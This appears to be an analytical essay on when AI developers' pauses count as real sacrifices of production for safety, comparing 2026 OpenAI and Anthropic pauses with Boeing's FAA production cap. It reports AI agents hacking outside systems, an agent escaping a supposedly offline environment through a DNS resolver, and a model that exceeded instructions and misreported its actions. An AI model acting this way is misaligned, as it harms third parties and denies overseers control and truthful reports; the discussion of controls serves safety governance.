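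Giving up production is difficult because, as Woods noticed, safety matters most when there is least to spare for it. Suppose a developer could cause a $10 billion accident. In a quiet period, another week of testing lowers the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $10 million, and costs $5 million in delayed sales. In a rush, staff have skipped so many other checks that the same week lowers the chance by 0.3 points, which is worth $30 million. But a rival is about to launch, so the week now costs $40 million, and the developer is less likely to test even though testing is worth three times as much.

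On those figures, the developer would be right to skip the week, at least by its own accounting. The paradox shows when a margin most needs protecting, but it doesn't prove that protecting it is always worth the lost production.

Woods proposes setting resources aside before the rush. He cites a study of weather forecasters in which the skilled ones arrived at work already looking for the day's most unsettled problem. They kept time free to investigate small discrepancies, most of which came to nothing. The less skilled forecasters reserved no time for this and reacted to whatever came up.

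### Telling a sacrifice from a convenient delay

Companies postpone work for many reasons and can describe nearly all of them as caution. A delay counts as a sacrifice only if the company gives up something it would otherwise have had. If the chips it needed were late anyway, it gave up nothing by waiting. The best evidence that it gave something up is a plan, dated before the decision to delay, that the company then failed to meet.

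The decision to give up production also has to come before the harm it is meant to prevent. Almost any organisation will stop work after an accident, so stopping then is weak evidence of what it will do under pressure a year later.

Finally, people have to use the time to rebuild the margin. A developer that pauses for a month and resumes with the same monitors and test environments has only postponed the danger. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's pauses a good first step but said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

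### What OpenAI stopped, and when

News reports often treat OpenAI's stoppages of 2026 as a single pause, but there were several.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | For how long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face attack | Resumed one workload at a time; many involving Astra were still paused on 18 August | The attack |
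| RL training on its latest models meant for release | Late July | Two weeks | The attack |
| Its largest planned RL run | Start date unpublished | Still on hold on 18 August | The attack and early evidence about Astra |
| All use of its most capable models | By 25 September | Until it had tightened its controls | An escape on 20 September |

Reports disagree most about why the two-week pause began. The discovery that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking can't have started it, although SiliconANGLE said it did. OpenAI reached that preliminary finding on 7 August, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already reported on 30 July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed the Hugging Face breach for a pause in training. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) also puts the start in late July. The finding about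 Astra could still have influenced how the pause ended. The confusion is understandable, because OpenAI announced everything together on 18 August and gave both the breach and the finding as reasons for slowing down.

The July pause was expensive, though OpenAI published no figure. Because it came after other companies had been attacked, it was more a repair than a sacrifice. OpenAI used the time to rebuild its environments, isolating risky workloads from the internet and from each other, removing shared services that an agent might take over, and cutting back standing permissions. It moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first, which was sensible because a blanket pause also stops the research that might make resuming safe.

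Kahn concludes that the August improvements were insufficient. On 20 September an agent was doing an information-search task in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. It sent questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver it could still reach, the service that turns website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI conceded a gap in its network controls. Questioning a chatbot is much milder than attacking a company, but the research group Transluce also found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend, so the full extent of the second failure is uncertain. OpenAI later resumed training and internal use with internet access blocked, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

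The hold on the largest run more plausibly counts as a sacrifice, because OpenAI had planned the run and used the delay to test its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller sacrifice. A few staff were trying out a model built for long tasks when it failed in ways that no existing test had covered. The company withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions, and then restored limited access. That is how a pause should work, but it gave up little production because the model had so few users.

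OpenAI's clearest sacrifice of production in 2026 came on 28 September, when it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), tests had found that it could go beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done. The launch had been planned for October, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Beaumont reports a delay, while the other two report a cancellation, which would be the larger loss.

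The timing makes it somewhat easier to explain the decision without assuming that OpenAI's priorities had changed. OpenAI had paused training only days earlier, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day. Holding back a model that overstepped its instructions was probably less awkward that week than launching it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell cars whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

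### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after incidents involving its own agents. Like OpenAI's July pause, this was mainly repair. Nolan mentions an earlier step that better fits the definition of a sacrifice. From April, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers from product work to security work, months before it knew that any of its models had broken into an outside system.

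In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced two further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model, the long first phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for the model's weights than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

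If this account is right, the delay meets all three conditions. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay came before the new model existed, and it had a stated purpose. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. She also notes that the essay appeared less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when investors might want speed.

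Outsiders can't yet check how much production Anthropic is giving up. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that using such a public announcement as cover would be egregious, and that somebody inside would probably expose it. The risk of exposure is some protection, but a schedule dated before the decision would be better, as would a list of the security measures that have to work before pretraining starts. If January came with the list unfinished and Anthropic waited, there would be little doubt that it was giving up production for security.

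The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, questions how much the delay achieves. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about an hour and a half per day of delay. He thinks the median is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because only pretraining stops, while the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

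Lifland's estimate weakens any claim that Anthropic has slowed progress at the frontier, but it matters less for the safety margin. Engineers who need six weeks to secure the weights still get six weeks, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. The estimate would matter more if the continuing research produced models that needed the stronger security before that security was ready.

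Amodei's other measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable. He presents this as an experiment and a small step toward a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The purpose is to stop AI from improving AI so fast that people lose control of the process.

Lifland expects more from this than from the pretraining delay. If Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid automation, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous AI model,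 which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had asked for a slower pace so that safety work could keep up, and Gould and Bostock quote his hope of gaining "even an extra year or two". On their figures, the 14-day wait would gain about a tenth of a year and the 60-day wait about a third.

It is also unclear what staff will do with the 14 days. OpenAI took longer than that to settle Astra's rating, so a developer that found something worrying on the first day might still be unsure about it when the wait ended.

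### Is a small sacrifice better than none?

The mathematician Olle Häggström is the harshest critic. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from a system it cannot control, and that nobody makes progress during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that system by 84 days, and he considers even that estimate generous. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do.

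Amodei thinks stopping is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and the world would lose its benefits. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, uses numbers to argue for continuing. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when somebody else does, then Anthropic would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 40% by stopping on its own. The conclusion depends on those two guesses and on the assumption that stopping wouldn't persuade anyone else to slow down. A company's leaders are also poorly placed to judge how much safer their company is than its competitors.

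Lifland takes a position between the two. He welcomes the steps but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports several of Amodei's legislative proposals, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he objects to the assumption that competent engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. He thinks Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

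These critics mostly dispute how large the sacrifice should be. A small one can still be useful practice, because a company that has never delayed anything doesn't know who would decide, which contracts would suffer or how staff would react. Lifland gives practice as one reason to welcome the 14-day wait. One risk is that the company will come to see 14 days as all that caution requires.

### Independent, involved, informed and informative

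Whether a company makes sacrifice decisions depends partly on who can raise the subject and who has to listen. After the loss of *Columbia*, congressional staff reviewing NASA's reforms asked Woods how to design a safety organisation. He eventually answered that it must be independent, involved, informed and informative.

To be independent, the safety group needs leaders who are chosen by and accountable to people outside the normal chain of command, and money that managers at headquarters can't withhold. To be involved, it must take part in everyday decisions, such as setting technical standards, granting waivers, reviewing readiness and defining what counts as an anomaly. To be informed, it must find out how people really do the work, which may differ from the written procedure. To be informative, it must use that knowledge to show managers where they have misjudged a risk and where to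 invest.

Woods acknowledges that a safety group's independence can conflict with its involvement in daily work. A group with its own budget and its own boss can object freely, but it may soon lose touch with the work. If its members sit in every launch meeting, they know what is happening but may start to feel the same deadline pressure as everyone else. Managers who feel threatened by bad news also stop inviting the people who bring it, and the safety group then spends its time tabulating figures that nobody needs. At best, Woods hopes the tension between independence and involvement will be constructive.

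His remedy for safety staff who can stop work but can't help with it is to give them their own resources. If they find that engineers respond badly to strange test results, for instance, they can pay for training and rehearsals. He offers no data comparing organisations that meet his four requirements with those that don't, so his design is reasoned but untested.

AI developers do fairly well at involving safety staff. At OpenAI, safety staff share responsibility for answering the most severe alerts with the security and research teams. Independence is weaker, because some of the people judging an alert may want the run to finish. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about releases, but the company's leaders can reject them. Leaders did accept researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, but that is little evidence of what they would do with advice they didn't want to follow.

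Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei committed Anthropic to having them in September and wants the law to require them. They can learn things that no published report contains, and the company's managers don't decide their promotions. But unless they can also delay a run, the people with independence still aren't the people with authority, and a safety organisation most needs both just before a launch.

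### A fishery that doesn't regrow

Woods compares safety with a shared resource such as a fishery. Each crew gains by catching a few more fish, but if every crew does so, the stock collapses. Similarly, each manager under pressure uses up a little of the safety margin that everyone in the organisation depends on, as the departments responsible for the *Herald of Free Enterprise* did.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reviewed how people manage shared resources and found that overuse is not inevitable. She also found that the usual remedy, an authority that orders everyone to take less, works poorly. Better results came from several authorities with overlapping powers, none of which could dictate to the rest. These results also depended on communication, shared norms, trust and a willingness to return favours. Woods sees his safety organisation as a link between such authorities, close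 enough to the work to know what is happening and far enough from it to see the whole.

Competing AI developers are in the same position as fishing crews who would all accept a smaller catch if the others did too. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together.

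The comparison with fishing fails in two ways. Fishing crews notice smaller catches long before the last fish is gone, while a safety margin can shrink without any sign. A fish stock also recovers if people leave it alone, but a pause restores a safety margin only if somebody uses the pause to rebuild it.

Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on shared norms, with one company's good practice pushing others to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in it. If so, the recruits a safety practice attracts partly make up for what the company sacrificed to adopt it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also points out that Anthropic takes part in the race to build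 powerful AI in order to lead the race on safety, and so speeds up both, a tension Amodei admits.

### Boeing and the monthly limit

Boeing's recent history shows why pressure from outside a company can help protect safety margins. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long allowed selected Boeing employees to certify parts of the company's designs on its behalf. These employees knew the work well and were closely involved in it, but they depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 company survey, conducted while the 737 MAX was being certified, 39% of those who answered said they had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A House of Representatives committee published those figures after two MAX crashes had killed 346 people. The FAA had not fully understood the flight-control software involved in both crashes.

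After the crashes, the FAA began issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX itself instead of letting Boeing do it. That did not protect the aircraft Alaska Airlines received in October 2023. Workers at the factory had opened a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, so that others could repair some rivets. Nobody recorded the removal or refitted the four bolts that held the plug in place. On 5 January 2024 the plug blew out in flight over Oregon. No one died, largely because the seat beside it was empty.

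Later that month the FAA refused to let Boeing increase production of the MAX, which in practice capped it at 38 aircraft a month when Boeing had been planning for about 50. The cap removed much of the reward for rushing, because hurried work could no longer help Boeing sell more aircraft than the limit allowed. It also forced a sacrifice that Boeing's managers would have found hard to defend to shareholders if they had chosen it themselves.

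Boeing built far fewer than 38 a month for much of 2024, partly because it slowed the line to fix its quality problems and partly because of a strike, so the cap did not limit output in those months. The cap mattered more in 2025, when production recovered to 38 a month and Boeing had to satisfy the FAA before building more. The FAA raised the cap to 42 in October 2025, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines. Training, inspections and management, among other things, changed during the same period, so nobody can say how much of any improvement came from the cap.

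The cap's great practical advantage was that anyone can count aircraft. Lifland makes a similar argument about AI. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block a model until its developer has shown it to be safe, because the science of assessing a model's risk is still immature. Computing power is harder to count than aircraft but much easier to measure than safety. However, a crude limit will also hold back harmless work.

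### Staggered release and state laws

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch beforehand. The request came out of talks with the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy. Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during the preview.

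This was a request made before the model's release had caused any harm, whereas the FAA imposed its limit after an accident, using an established legal power over a manufacturer. The request applied to customers, and no limit on release could have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face the following month, because they were running in OpenAI's own tests. Amodei would give the government power to block internal training and use as well as releases. Lifland agrees, though he thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable.

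State laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest of those companies. That is too little to outweigh the cost of delaying a launch. Early incident reports could matter more than the fine, because customers and other regulators may act on them.

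An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time goes further, requiring an independent audit of large frontier developers every year from 2028. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could add to in most areas, which would produce something like Ostrom's overlapping authorities.

### When an audit becomes paperwork

Critics of audits argue that companies soon learn to produce the documents auditors want, and that both sides then treat those documents as proof that the work was done. Woods shares this worry and insists that a safety organisation must do more than compile a paper trail. The Alaska aircraft is good evidence for this concern. The FAA had signed the certificate, but the finished interior hid the place where the bolts belonged, and the paperwork didn't record their removal. The NTSB later found that the FAA's audits had failed to make sure Boeing fixed repeated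 problems with how it recorded the removal of parts.

Audits can also draw attention away from the hazard. If a developer's staff spend a week preparing documents for the auditor, they may have a week less for testing. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra and called for independent oversight, but warned that companies might turn the oversight arrangements to their own benefit.

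The reply is that these are faults in how people audit. Random inspections did reduce injuries at American workplaces, where inspectors could walk up to a machine and see that it had no guard. Someone auditing an AI developer can also check things directly. An auditor who only read the description of Anthropic's supposedly offline test environment would have passed it, but trying to open a web page from inside it would have revealed the fault in a minute.

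Annual audits also work less well for companies that replace their models every few months, because most of the models an audit covers will already be in use when the auditor arrives. The auditor can still test the procedures that the next model will go through, including whether the people responsible for stopping a run have ever stopped one. If they haven't, somebody must be able to delay the next model until they can stop a run.
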